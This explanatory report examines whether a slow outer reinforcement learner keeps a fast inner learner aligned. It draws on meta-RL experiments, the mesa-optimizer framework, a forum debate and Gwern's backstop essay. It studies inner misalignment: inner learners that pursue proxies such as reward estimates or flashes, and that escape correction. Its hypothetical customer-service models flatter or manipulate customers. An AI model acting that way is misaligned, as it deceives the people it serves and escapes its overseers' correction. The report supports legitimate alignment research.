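# Can a slow outer reinforcement learner keep a fast inner learner aligned with its objective?

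## What are the outer learner and the inner learner?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by reward. The system does something, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This usually produces a fixed skill, such as playing one particular game, but under some conditions it produces a system that itself learns. Such a system can enter a situation that never came up in training, try a few actions, and improve within minutes from the results, without further adjustment by the training algorithm.

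The outer learner is the slower process, which changes the system according to a score called the outer reward. The inner learner is the faster process that the outer learner has produced, and it adapts within a single task, conversation or lifetime. When the inner learner adapts by itself, does it keep pursuing the outer reward, or can it become steadily better at something else? Kaj Sotala and Adam Scholl asked roughly this question in an August 2020 forum exchange about research dating back to 2016 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

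### Reward, policy, weights

The system in training, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated room or a text conversation. At every step it observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a finish.

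Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate these terms with a racing game. The state includes the picture of the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering and braking, and the reward is 1 for reaching the finish line and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, a slow lap would score the same as a fast one. The designer therefore adds a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, and multiplies a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γᵗ. The return of an episode is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

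In the systems this report considers, the policy is a neural network. Its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes an input. Training changes the weights, usually by a small amount at a time, while the activations change at every step, even without training. In a recurrent network, some activations from one step feed into the next. This gives the network a memory, so what it received at step 3 can affect what it does at step 30.

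### A learner inside the activations

Ordinary reinforcement learning with large networks needs a lot of experience. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best systems of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes to master one Atari video game, equivalent to nearly 40 days of nonstop play, whereas a human player had needed two hours. They attributed the difference to the person's prior knowledge, which the network lacks. They used a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to find a fast one, rather than designing the fast one themselves with the right knowledge built in. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning. It trains a system by reinforcement over many tasks so that the system learns each new task quickly.

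Training starts from a task distribution, which is a range of related tasks and how often each comes up. The program draws one task, say a maze with a hidden target, and lets the network play several episodes in it. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its activations carry over from one episode to the next, but the program resets them when it draws another maze. All the episodes on one task make up a lifetime (Duan and colleagues write "trial"), and the outer learner adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the lifetime.

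The network learns to search and remember largely because the outer learner scores whole lifetimes. The target's location changes from maze to maze, so no fixed route scores well on average. A network that searches in the first episode and goes straight to the target in the second scores better, and the weight updates reinforce that behaviour. In small mazes, Duan and colleagues found that the trained network's successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Occasionally the network did not retain the target's location and searched for it again.

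Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the outer learner's target in a general form. In slightly simplified notation, with weights θ and a lifetime that ends with episode H, it is

J(θ) = E[ G(K) + G(K+1) + … + G(H) ],

where G(i) is the return of episode i, and the average E runs over tasks from the distribution and over chance events within them. K marks the first episode that counts. If every episode counts, the network has to earn from the first step. If the early ones are free, training produces bolder exploration, since a mistake there costs nothing. A change in how the outer learner keeps score is thus enough to change how the inner learner behaves.

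Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at nearly the same design at the same time as Duan's group, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They named three ingredients: a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a recurrent network, a series of related tasks, and an input that includes the last action and the last reward. To check whether the network had become a learner, they set the learning rate to zero after training, so that no weight could change, and gave the network new tasks.

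Many of those tasks were bandit problems, in which a player faces several slot-machine arms with unknown payouts and must decide how long to try them all before settling on one. The network trained for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each. With its weights then frozen, it lost less reward to poor choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms for such problems. It lost more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for them. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance.

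### Two arms, worked through

One of the bandits is simple enough to work through by hand. One of its two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1, and the reward is otherwise 0. A coin toss at the start of each task determines which arm is which. Wang and colleagues used this distribution as their "easy" setting.

A policy with no access to the past pulls the left arm with some fixed probability q. When left is the better arm, the policy earns 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) per pull, and when right is better, it earns 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q). The average of the two is 0.5 for every q, so more training cannot help.

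Now take a policy that stays with an arm after a 1 and switches after a 0. Its first pull is still a guess and earns 0.5. For the second pull there are four cases:

| First arm pulled | Payout | Probability, given that arm | Second arm pulled | Chance of a 1 on the second pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better | 1 | 0.9 | better | 0.9 |
| better | 0 | 0.1 | worse | 0.1 |
| worse | 1 | 0.1 | worse | 0.1 |
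| worse | 0 | 0.9 | better | 0.9 |

Whichever arm came first, the second pull earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average. Every later pull has the same average, so 100 pulls earn about 81.7 in total, compared with 50 for the policy without memory and 90 for a player who knew the better arm from the start.

A policy that keeps a tally of hints does better still. A 1 suggests that the arm just pulled is the better one, and a 0 suggests that the other arm is. Each hint is correct with probability 0.9. After three pulls, the majority of hints points to the better arm with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, so following the majority on the fourth pull gives an expected reward of 0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.1, or about 0.878.

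The weights stay fixed throughout, yet the same network settles mostly on whichever arm yields more reward in its current task. The weights hold a rule that suits all the tasks, while the inputs and activations carry information about which arm has yielded more reward lately in the current one. The stay-or-switch rule needs only the last pull, which arrives as input, but the tally needs activations that persist from one pull to the next.

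It is fairly easy to see how the outer learner could produce this inner learner. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues used compares the reward received with the network's prediction, then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward than predicted become more likely. Over thousands of tasks, the adjustments towards "pull left" cancel out because left is the better arm only half the time, while those towards "repeat the arm that was just rewarded" add up. Without reward in its input, the network has no basis for such a rule and stays at 0.5, the chance performance that Wang and colleagues observed.

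### How far the inner learner can differ from the outer one

The algorithm that runs in the activations can differ from the one that trained the weights. Wang and colleagues trained a network on bandits whose reward probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and fast in others. They then froze the weights, which set the outer learning rate to zero, and fitted a simple learning model to the network's choices. Its effective learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes, which is appropriate because old results become outdated sooner there. In another test, one of eleven arms gave a low reward that encoded which other arm had the highest reward. The network pulled the informative arm first, although its expected reward was 0.55 and any other arm's was 1.4, and then switched to the best arm and stayed there. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and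 colleagues (2019) trained a network on small causal graphs, using an outer algorithm with no built-in notion of causality. The frozen network could then intervene on variables and draw causal conclusions in 408 graphs it had not seen in training.

The inner learner is fast because it relies on assumptions learned from its training tasks. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on bandits with linked arms, where one arm's payout reveals the other's, did worse than networks trained on independent arms when both were tested on independent arms.

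The AI safety company Conjecture argued in *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) that an inner learner is close to inevitable, even when nobody set out to build one. It claimed that four conditions are enough: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, a memory, and a distribution of tasks. Most training meets all four. Even one maze with a random starting position is, strictly, a distribution of tasks.

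This is a good argument that inner learners are possible and useful in most settings, but a weaker argument that training will find them. In a picture-matching task, Wang and colleagues reported that 43% of training runs with the best settings reached top performance, and only 26% with a simpler network. On Duan and colleagues' hardest bandit, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their network averaged a total reward of 438.9, while the Gittins index averaged 463.7. They then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, and it matched them. So the network could represent the better algorithm, but the outer learner had failed to find it. It is also not always clear what counts as an inner learner. Conjecture grants that the line between a learner and a system that merely adapts during a task is blurred, and the stay-or-switch rule could be called either the simplest learning algorithm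 or a reflex.

### Three meanings of "slow"

People call the outer learner slow for different reasons, which often apply together. An argument that relies on one of these reasons may not hold when only another applies.

The outer learner may make few updates, but each can draw on a lot of data. Duan and colleagues allowed at most 1,000 updates to the weights in their bandit experiments, while the activations changed at every pull. Each weight update used a batch of size 250,000.

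The outer learner may get little information from each update. This has become the usual complaint about reinforcement learning on language models, where an episode can be a long piece of written reasoning with one score at the end. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* roughly estimates that training on example text supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a score at the end supplies about one bit per episode, whatever its length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, went through 5.3 million episodes over 10,400 training steps. At one bit per episode, that is less than a megabyte. Episodes have since grown longer, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of tokens for a single, often binary, reward. The paper also calls this way of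 counting naive and describes it as puzzling that the training works as well as it does. In the bandit tasks, the outer learner receives every reward that the inner learner receives, so information is scarce because of scoring only at the end, not because there are two levels.

The outer learner may also be slow in the sense that it needs many samples in total. Wang's experiment used 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, or two million pulls, to train a network that can pick out the better of two arms in a handful of pulls. In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) attribute this need for data to two causes. Weight changes have to be small, or new learning overwrites old. And a generic network starts with very weak assumptions about what it will meet, so it needs a lot of data to rule out the alternatives. The inner learner is fast because the outer learner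 has already ruled them out. Beck and colleagues describe a trade-off in which training a learner takes far more data than training a skill, but the gain comes later, in every new task where a few episodes are enough.

### The same pattern in other systems

Natural selection, which changes genes over many generations, is like an outer learner, and the brains it has produced, which learn within one life, are like inner learners. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw this parallel in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, but warn that it will not stand up to intense scrutiny. Botvinick and colleagues describe a hypothesis that the brain itself contains both kinds of learner, with slow, dopamine-driven changes in synapses tuning the circuits of the prefrontal cortex until the activity there runs its own learning procedure. In a language model, the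 outer learner is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers adjust the weights using reward and other feedback. The inner learner is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the text before it without changing its weights.

### Inner and outer alignment

Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms that distinguish two ways such a system can go wrong. Outer alignment is agreement between the outer reward and what the designers want. Inner alignment is agreement between the outer reward and the inner objective, which is whatever the inner learner's adaptation actually tends to increase.

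Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on the satisfaction score that customers give at the end of a chat. The model learns to work out which kind of flattery each customer likes best, and the scores rise. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the inner learner is pursuing high scores, as it was trained to, but the company wanted solved problems. Now suppose instead that short chats happened to score well in training, and the model learned to find out what will make each customer leave soonest. Later it meets customers who resent this and give it low scores, but it keeps getting better at making them leave. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the inner learner is pursuing short chats rather than high scores, and it would be one even if the score perfectly measured what the company wanted.

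Whether a slow learner can keep a fast one aligned is a question about inner alignment, which concerns whether the inner learner's adaptation continues to serve the outer reward, regardless of whether that reward is a good one. Hubinger and colleagues wrote their definition for a narrower class of systems, those that search through options and rank them by an objective represented inside the system. The stay-or-switch rule does no such search, but its adaptation reliably increases the number of 1s, so increasing that number is its inner objective in a looser sense.

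## Does the inner learner have an objective of its own?

An inner learner can be aligned or misaligned only if its adaptation tends towards something. The stay-or-switch rule tends towards more 1s without representing that goal, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. In 2020, Scholl described DeepMind's results on the forum as tentative evidence that training readily produces optimizers inside networks. The main question in the replies was whether the results showed anything about the inside of a network.

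### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the results followed from basic theory. A bandit player cannot see which arm is better. Problems like this, where the current observation leaves out something that affects reward, are called partially observed, and the best policy for them generally must depend on the history of observations. A training algorithm that works will therefore find a policy that tries the arms first and then settles on the better one. Shah compared this to a network that uses the ball's position to play Pong. The bandit player uses a record of payouts instead, and people call its policy a learning algorithm because AI researchers have long studied bandits as learning problems.

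Shah agreed that the learning happens in the activations and that "a separate learning algorithm" is a reasonable description, but he objected to people changing their minds because of it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that such a network searches through options internally, and expects good bandit play with probability 0.95 if it does and 0.90 if it does not. After seeing good play, that person should raise the 20% estimate to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.72), or about 21%.

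Scholl gave three replies. First, the DeepMind researchers were surprised by their own result, and all but one of them had co-written machine learning papers before. Second, they had run an experiment to distinguish a learner that repeats whatever was rewarded from one that predicts the consequences of its actions and plans, and they concluded that theirs plans. Third, Scholl found it hard to imagine how the maze network of Duan's group could find its target quickly without doing something that deserves to be called search.

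Shah granted that the surprise counted against his claim that any expert would have predicted this. The other two replies don't show that a network searches through plans in its activations. A network can search a maze by walking down corridors until it finds a target, without searching through plans internally. The planning experiment comes closer, but it also measured choices, and a network can store the choices a planner would make without planning.

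Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, raised a related objection, suggesting that the policy might be as simple as usually picking whichever image had given the most reward over the last ten steps. The writer Gwern replied that such a rule would be suboptimal and would need only one unit to keep track of that image. He said researchers in the field were claiming something stronger, that the network's activity tracks everything in the history that an ideal player would need. That claim is about the inside of the network, and researchers can test it.

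Evan Hubinger agreed with Shah on the main point and said the results were not evidence about internal structure. This puzzled Scholl because Hubinger's 2019 paper had listed the work of Duan's group among the closest existing things to a learned optimizer. The two positions are compatible, because a system can be the best available candidate for a learned optimizer before anyone has checked what algorithm it runs.

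### Search, control and behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment for a narrower class of systems, those that search using an explicit internal objective. They call these systems mesa-optimizers and the objective the mesa-objective. "Mesa", Greek for below, is meant as the opposite of "meta". Whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how its behaviour looks. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so, because its designer already did that searching.

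A small calculation shows how little behaviour may reveal. A player has two pulls left. The left arm is known to pay 1 with probability 0.55, and the right arm is untried, with every payout rate equally likely. Pulling left twice earns 1.10 on average. Pulling right first earns 0.5, and then there are two cases. If the first pull pays, the chance that the right arm pays again is 2/3, so the player stays. If it does not, the player goes back to the left arm. The total is

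0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108,

so trying the unknown arm is slightly better. A player that works through these branches and adds up the payouts is searching by an explicit objective. But the two options break even when the known arm pays with probability 5/9, so a player with the stored rule "try the untried arm if the other pays less than 5/9" makes exactly the same choices. It compares one number with another and never adds up a payout.

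Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, used the terms mesa-search and mesa-control for two kinds of inner optimizer. A mesa-searcher generates options and evaluates them, while a mesa-controller steers towards a result by simpler means, as a thermostat does. Demski thought inner reinforcement learning was a strong counterexample to the view that controllers are harmless because they do not plan with a model of the world. In his view, such a learner may adapt to new situations and produce new, clever behaviour even if it does not meet the definition of a searcher.

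Demski was less sure that existing systems did this. He imagined a weather predictor that found during training that long rainy spells tend to continue. With its weights frozen, it predicts rain better and better as the rainy days add up. This looks like learning, but the predictor is only applying a good model of the weather that it already had. A network may likewise be working out which familiar task it is in, rather than learning a new one. Demski thought there was no sharp line between the two, and he expected larger systems to come closer to learning. After Shah's criticism, he added that the DeepMind work was only weak evidence for this.

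Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective, without reference to its internal mechanism, as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed choices. By this definition everything has an objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave as it does. A behavioural objective is useful only if it predicts what the system will do in situations that weren't used to infer it.

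An agent's choices also don't uniquely determine its objective. *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an agent can behave identically under different combinations of reward and world model, so even infinite data may not identify the right combination. The stay-or-switch rule fits a player who likes 1s and believes that a good arm stays good, but it also fits one who likes 0s and believes, as some gamblers do, that an arm that has just given a 1 is due for a 0. Assuming that training produces accurate beliefs would rule out the second player, but that is an assumption about the player's internal workings.

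### What trained networks keep in memory

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) directly tested Gwern's claim about ideal players a few months after the forum exchange. It compared trained recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal players. A Bayes-optimal player starts from the true frequencies of the tasks, updates them correctly after each observation, and then chooses whatever gives the best expected result.

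One of their tasks was to predict tosses of a coin whose bias the program drew afresh each time, with all biases equally likely. After h heads and t tails, the Bayes-optimal forecast for heads is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2). The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both give 3/5. Because the order makes no difference, an ideal forecaster needs to remember only the two counts. These counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that contains everything the best decision requires.

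The researchers trained ten networks on each of fourteen tasks, ten in prediction and four with two-armed bandits. Each task lasted 20 steps and was simple enough for them to calculate the ideal solution. The prediction networks learned from the accuracy of their forecasts, and only the bandit networks learned by reinforcement. The ten networks trained on each task differed early in training but ended up behaving almost identically to one another and to the Bayes-optimal agent. They still did so when tests ran for 30 steps.

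Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states of the trained network and the Bayes-optimal player using a method from theoretical computer science. They trained a separate small network to translate one player's internal state into the other's, then checked whether the second player, placed in the translated state, would produce the same output as the first. Translation from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal player worked very well, but in the opposite direction the outputs did not always agree. The researchers suspect that the networks remember more than they need. For example, a network may end in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, since training does not reward it for forgetting the order.

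This is good evidence that the network contains the information an ideal player needs, but it is weaker evidence about the algorithm than the paper's title suggests. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks often had states that translated well, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state for every history. If the counts can be read off almost any such network, and the trained one plays almost perfectly, then a successful translation into the ideal player adds little to what we already knew from its play. The result also depends on the network being able to represent the ideal policy and on training reaching it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that either condition may fail in harder tasks, and training did not reach the ideal policy on the 50-armed bandit used by Duan's group.

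Ideal play on these bandits does not require search either. Twenty pulls of two arms that pay 0 or 1 can unfold in 4²⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion, but a player who tracks only the number of wins and losses on each arm faces just 8,855 situations. A table with one action for each would play perfectly. The ideal player in the experiment was also closer to a table than to a planner. It looked up each arm's Gittins index among values computed in advance and pulled the arm with the highest index. Chess and Go have no comparably small table, which is why strong programs look ahead, and it is more natural to expect learned search in games like these. Even when a network plans, training may not have produced the planning. TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues give as an example of an optimizer, plans because its designers built planning into it.

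Near-perfect play at least narrows down the behavioural objective. A Bayes-optimal player in the usual sense maximizes only the average return, so it is indifferent between a certain payout of 1 and a coin toss for 0 or 2. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and obtained agents that were sensitive to risk, and others that acted differently when they recognised that they lacked knowledge. An inner learner that maximizes the average therefore does so because of how it was trained, not by nature.

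### An error signal inside a language model

A different kind of evidence comes from switching off part of a trained model to see which behaviour suffers. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. They were looking for the temporal-difference error, the quantity that drives many reinforcement learning algorithms. If Q(s, a) is the learner's current estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the error is

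δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to its old estimate. Suppose it values a move at 2, receives nothing, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 5. With γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and the estimate for the move goes up even though no reward has arrived yet.

In the first task, the model was prompted to maximize reward. It chose left or right twice per episode and received a reward only after the second choice. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven to help the model explore. The 70-billion-parameter model often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion parameters stayed at about chance. Q-learning, which updates its estimates by the error above, fitted the large model's choices better than a variant that used only immediate reward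 (misfit scores of 2,729 and 2,864; lower is better). A model that only repeated frequent past actions scored 5,745, worse than chance.

Demircan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When the researchers set it to zero, the model earned less reward and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature with the lowest correlation in that block to zero did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning.

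The intervention goes further than observing that the model improves, because it links the improvement to a particular internal signal. However, the match is partial and was found in one model. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variance, the autoencoders were specific to each task, and the researchers did not work out how the model computes the signal.

An error signal is not enough to give a model an objective either. In another task studied by Demircan and colleagues, the model read a sequence of places visited on a random walk and had to predict the next one, with no reward. They again found a feature that followed a temporal-difference error, here about which places were likely to come up later, with a correlation of 0.60. Switching it off reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The same kind of mechanism can therefore be used to maximize reward in one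 task and to make predictions in another. In the first task, the goal of maximizing reward came from the prompt, whereas the training that Demircan and colleagues credit with producing the mechanism rewarded only text prediction. An inner learner's goal can thus depend on what it reads as well as on its weights.

### How much of an objective is enough

Researchers can test whether an inner learner is coupled to the outer reward by freezing the weights, letting the system adapt over many lifetimes, and recording which quantities rise as it adapts. If payouts rise in task after task, whichever arm is the good one, then increasing payouts is a behavioural objective with some predictive power. If something else keeps rising while payouts fall, the inner learner has decoupled from the outer reward. The test doesn't require knowing whether the inner learner searches, because both findings would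 hold for a mesa-searcher, a mesa-controller or a very large table.

A player that searches and a player that has stored a threshold can act differently in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that the player with two pulls left now has three, and that the known arm pays with probability 0.57. Trying the untried arm first now yields about 1.75 expected payouts, compared with 1.71 for staying with the known arm, because there is more time to benefit from a good discovery. A player that searches will recalculate and try the untried arm. A player with the stored threshold of 5/9 will stay with the known arm, because 0.57 is above the threshold, and will lose about 0.04 of a payout on average.

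Here the searcher does better, but only because it adds up the right quantity. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's behaviour to follow its mesa-objective more reliably than the outer reward when circumstances change, because it computes its actions from the mesa-objective. If the searcher instead counted flashes of a light that had always accompanied payouts in training, it would recalculate just as competently to get more flashes. The player with the stored threshold would adapt less well to new conditions, but it would not devise new ways of getting flashes without payouts.

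## Why expect the outer learner to keep the inner one aligned?

Scholl wrote up an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, in a forum post. Botvinick's group thought that the brain, too, contains a slow learner that trains a fast one. If so, Scholl would have expected the fast learner to go wrong now and then, badly enough to kill the organism, yet most people function fairly well. The clearest case of such a failure he could think of was anorexia. He ended the post by wondering how evolution had kept these fast learners from ending up with goals completely unlike the original ones.

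One commenter doubted that there was a puzzle, because very different goals call for many of the same means, such as staying alive and gathering resources. A person whose fast learner had become misaligned might therefore still look functional. Sotala took the puzzle seriously and gave a reason to expect the two learners to stay aligned.

### The exchange between Sotala and Scholl

Sotala began with the experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which training produced an inner learner that was more specialised than the outer one but worked at the same task. The inner learner survived training because it did that task better. If circumstances change so that the specialised behaviour earns less reward, the outer learner will gradually reshape the inner one, as long as training continues. In the meantime, Sotala thought, the inner objective would probably still be recognisable as a special case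 of the outer one. He compared this to older people whose habits suit the society of their youth but who can still pick up new ones.

He thought catastrophic misalignment was more likely in a case like evolution, which takes a very long time to correct anything after a drastic change. The experiments led him to think that even the slower process in the brain works over days rather than years.

Scholl then restated Sotala's argument to check that he had understood it. In his summary, the inner learner is probably aligned because training selected it for being good at the outer learner's objective. If it deviates, it receives less reward, which causes it to change back. This correction should come quickly because the two learners work on similar time scales. Sotala agreed, but added that "quickly" is relative to how much structure the inner learner has built up, so the correction may sometimes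 come too late to be useful.

Scholl was not convinced that the outer learner would keep the inner one aligned, especially in more powerful systems. An inner learner has to estimate how much outer reward its actions will bring. He found it plausible that it would come to pursue these estimates more than the reward itself, and that the estimates could then diverge from the reward. Sotala agreed that this happens, and said that many exotic sexual fetishes looked like examples. He then noticed that this example counted against his argument, because fetishes generally emerge early in life and don't get corrected afterward.

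The example is hard to interpret because a person has two outer learners, natural selection and the brain's reward system. A fetish that replaces reproduction is clearly a failure by natural selection's objective, but it keeps producing reward, so the reward system may have no error to correct.

### Selection, correction and speed

Sotala's argument has three premises. The selection premise is that whatever survives training earned outer reward during training. The correction premise is that an inner learner that strays from what the outer learner rewards earns less reward, which triggers a change in the inner learner. The speed premise is that this change comes soon enough to matter.

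Correction and speed are reasons to expect alignment only while the outer learner is running. When the weights are frozen, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues or in a language model's in-context learning, only selection during training can keep the inner learner aligned.

### What the highest score guarantees

The outer objective J(θ) is the expected return over the task distribution. As a sum over tasks, it is

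J(θ) = Σ p(τ) V(θ, τ).

Here p(τ) is how often training draws task τ, and V(θ, τ) is the network's average total reward over a lifetime on that task. Let J* be the highest score any policy could reach.

A network with a score close to J* must behave well in the situations it often meets. Suppose it reaches a situation h, meaning a particular history of observations and actions, in a fraction q of its lifetimes. From there on it earns d less, on average, than the best policy could earn with the same information. Now replace its behaviour after h with the best behaviour and leave everything else alone. The score rises by q × d, and it cannot rise above J*. Therefore

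d ≤ (J* − J(θ)) / q.

Suppose each lifetime has 100 pulls, each with a reward of at most 1, and a network scores within 0.1 of the maximum. In a situation that comes up in half of its lifetimes, it can lose at most 0.2 compared with the best behaviour. In a situation that comes up once in 1,000 lifetimes, the bound is 100, which is the most any network could lose anyway. If q is zero, there is no bound, even for a network that reaches J* exactly.

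So a network that maximises J behaves as well as possible in every situation it meets in training. This supports Sotala's selection premise, but only about behaviour, because J depends only on what the network does. Two inner learners that act identically throughout training therefore get the same score, even if they pursue different objectives.

In the two-armed bandit with payout rates of 0.9 and 0.1, earnings after training can depend heavily on whether a player follows payouts or a signal that accompanied them in training. Suppose a light flashes with every payout during training. One player applies the stay-or-switch rule to payouts and another applies it to flashes, so they make the same choices and each earns about 81.7 in 100 pulls. The light is then rewired to flash only when an arm pays nothing. The player who follows payouts still earns 81.7. The player who follows flashes now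 leaves the better arm whenever it pays, and earns only 18.3 while still collecting about 81.7 flashes.

Scholl's worry has the same form, with the inner learner's estimate of reward in place of the light. If the estimate often differs from the actual reward during training, following the estimate reduces reward, and selection works against it. If the two differ only later, selection has had no chance to act, so alignment depends on correction.

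### When correction fails to start

If training continues after the rewiring, the player who follows flashes should be easy to correct, because it loses more than 63 points per lifetime. But training can strengthen a better behavior only after the network has tried it.

Let p be the probability that the network follows payouts in a given lifetime rather than flashes, and let D be the extra reward for doing so, here about 63.4. A network typically computes such a probability from an unrestricted number z, as p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training adjusts z in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. This slope is

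p(1 − p)D.

The slope is about 15.8 when the network follows payouts half the time, but only about 0.06, or 250 times smaller, when it does so once in 1,000 lifetimes. In the second case there is almost no pressure to change, even though the loss from the bad habit is almost twice as large. This is one way an inner learner can become harder to correct as its habits settle, which was the point of Sotala's qualification.

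An inner learner can also avoid ever trying the behaviour that would earn more reward. A participant in the forum thread described how religious groups often keep their members away from certain temptations. The brain's dopamine system can only reinforce what a person already does, so it cannot reinforce forbidden behaviour that never happens. Modest rewards for approved behaviour strengthen the effect. The participant thought that a person could do this alone, though a community makes it easier.

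The outer learner learns only from situations that the inner learner enters, which is a serious problem for the correction premise. A policy that reached J* could not gain by entering a situation it avoids. But a network still in training may be far from J*, and if it avoids a situation where it could do better, it gets no evidence of that. Designers can make the network act at random some of the time, but a few random steps may not be enough if the better alternative requires a long sequence of unfamiliar actions. Even when correction starts, it may be too slow to keep up with changing circumstances.

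### A slow signal as a backstop

An earlier essay by Gwern, *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes systems with a slow, crude outer learner and a fast, clever inner one. The slow learner learns from a signal based on real outcomes, such as death, bankruptcy or the number of offspring. The fast learner uses richer signals that arrive sooner but may be misleading. Gwern claims that the slow signal both trains the fast learner and limits how far it can go wrong.

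He asks the reader to imagine running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions about staff, premises and advertising, and years later receives a single bit of information about all of them. Nobody could work out from that bit which decisions were good. Real firms therefore manage themselves by quicker measures, such as the number of daily users, and by social means, such as the esteem of colleagues. A firm can do very well by its internal measures while losing money, but eventually it has to make a profit or close.

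Gwern's account gives a weaker guarantee than Sotala's argument, because the inner learner can stray for a long time before it is stopped. Gwern notes that a large corporation like Sears may take decades to fail. Bankruptcy also removes a firm rather than returning it to the pursuit of profit, so any resulting alignment is found only among the firms that survive.

Removing failures is not enough to produce steady improvement either. Evolution needs entities that vary, face selection and copy themselves, and Gwern argues that firms do not copy themselves. A new company set up by a successful one may lack whatever made its parent successful. He concludes that, new technology aside, the average corporation seems little more efficient than one of 50 years ago, and that bankruptcy mostly keeps efficiency from falling below a baseline. Neural networks suit an outer learner better than firms do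 in this respect, because a computer can copy a successful network exactly.

The inner learner must also be unable to disable the backstop. Gwern interprets pain as such a backstop, which keeps people's plans tied to the state of their bodies. He retells a case from Brand's book *The Gift of Pain*, in which researchers built gloves and socks for people who had lost the sense of pain through leprosy or diabetes. The gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned of danger, but patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The researchers then added electric shocks, and Brand saw patients switch off the shocks, do the dangerous thing and switch them on again. The patients understood what the signal was for, but it no longer constrained them because they could disable it.

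### Capture the Flag

Gwern's example from machine learning is a DeepMind experiment with an explicit formula for each objective. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. In training, two teams of two players tried to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes won. The agents received the screen image and the game's points. The map layout changed from game to game.

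An agent takes 4,500 actions in one game, so a win or a loss gives very little information about any of them. Agents that received no other reward learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own table of 13 numbers, one for each scored event. The events included picking up the flag, capturing it, tagging an opponent (which sends that player back to base) and conceding a capture. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trained the agent's network to maximise

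J_inner = E[ Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ],

where ρₜ stands for the event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the agent's own number for that event, and γ is the discount factor. A slower, evolutionary process adjusted the tables to maximise

J_outer = P(the agent's team wins).

Thirty agents trained in parallel, with and against one another. From time to time the program compared two of them, and if match results showed that one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network, table and training settings. Each copied number in the table then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. The agent then trained for 1,000 games before it could change this way again. Training lasted about 450,000 games, so an agent could go through at most about 450 of these changes, while reinforcement learning adjusted its network throughout.

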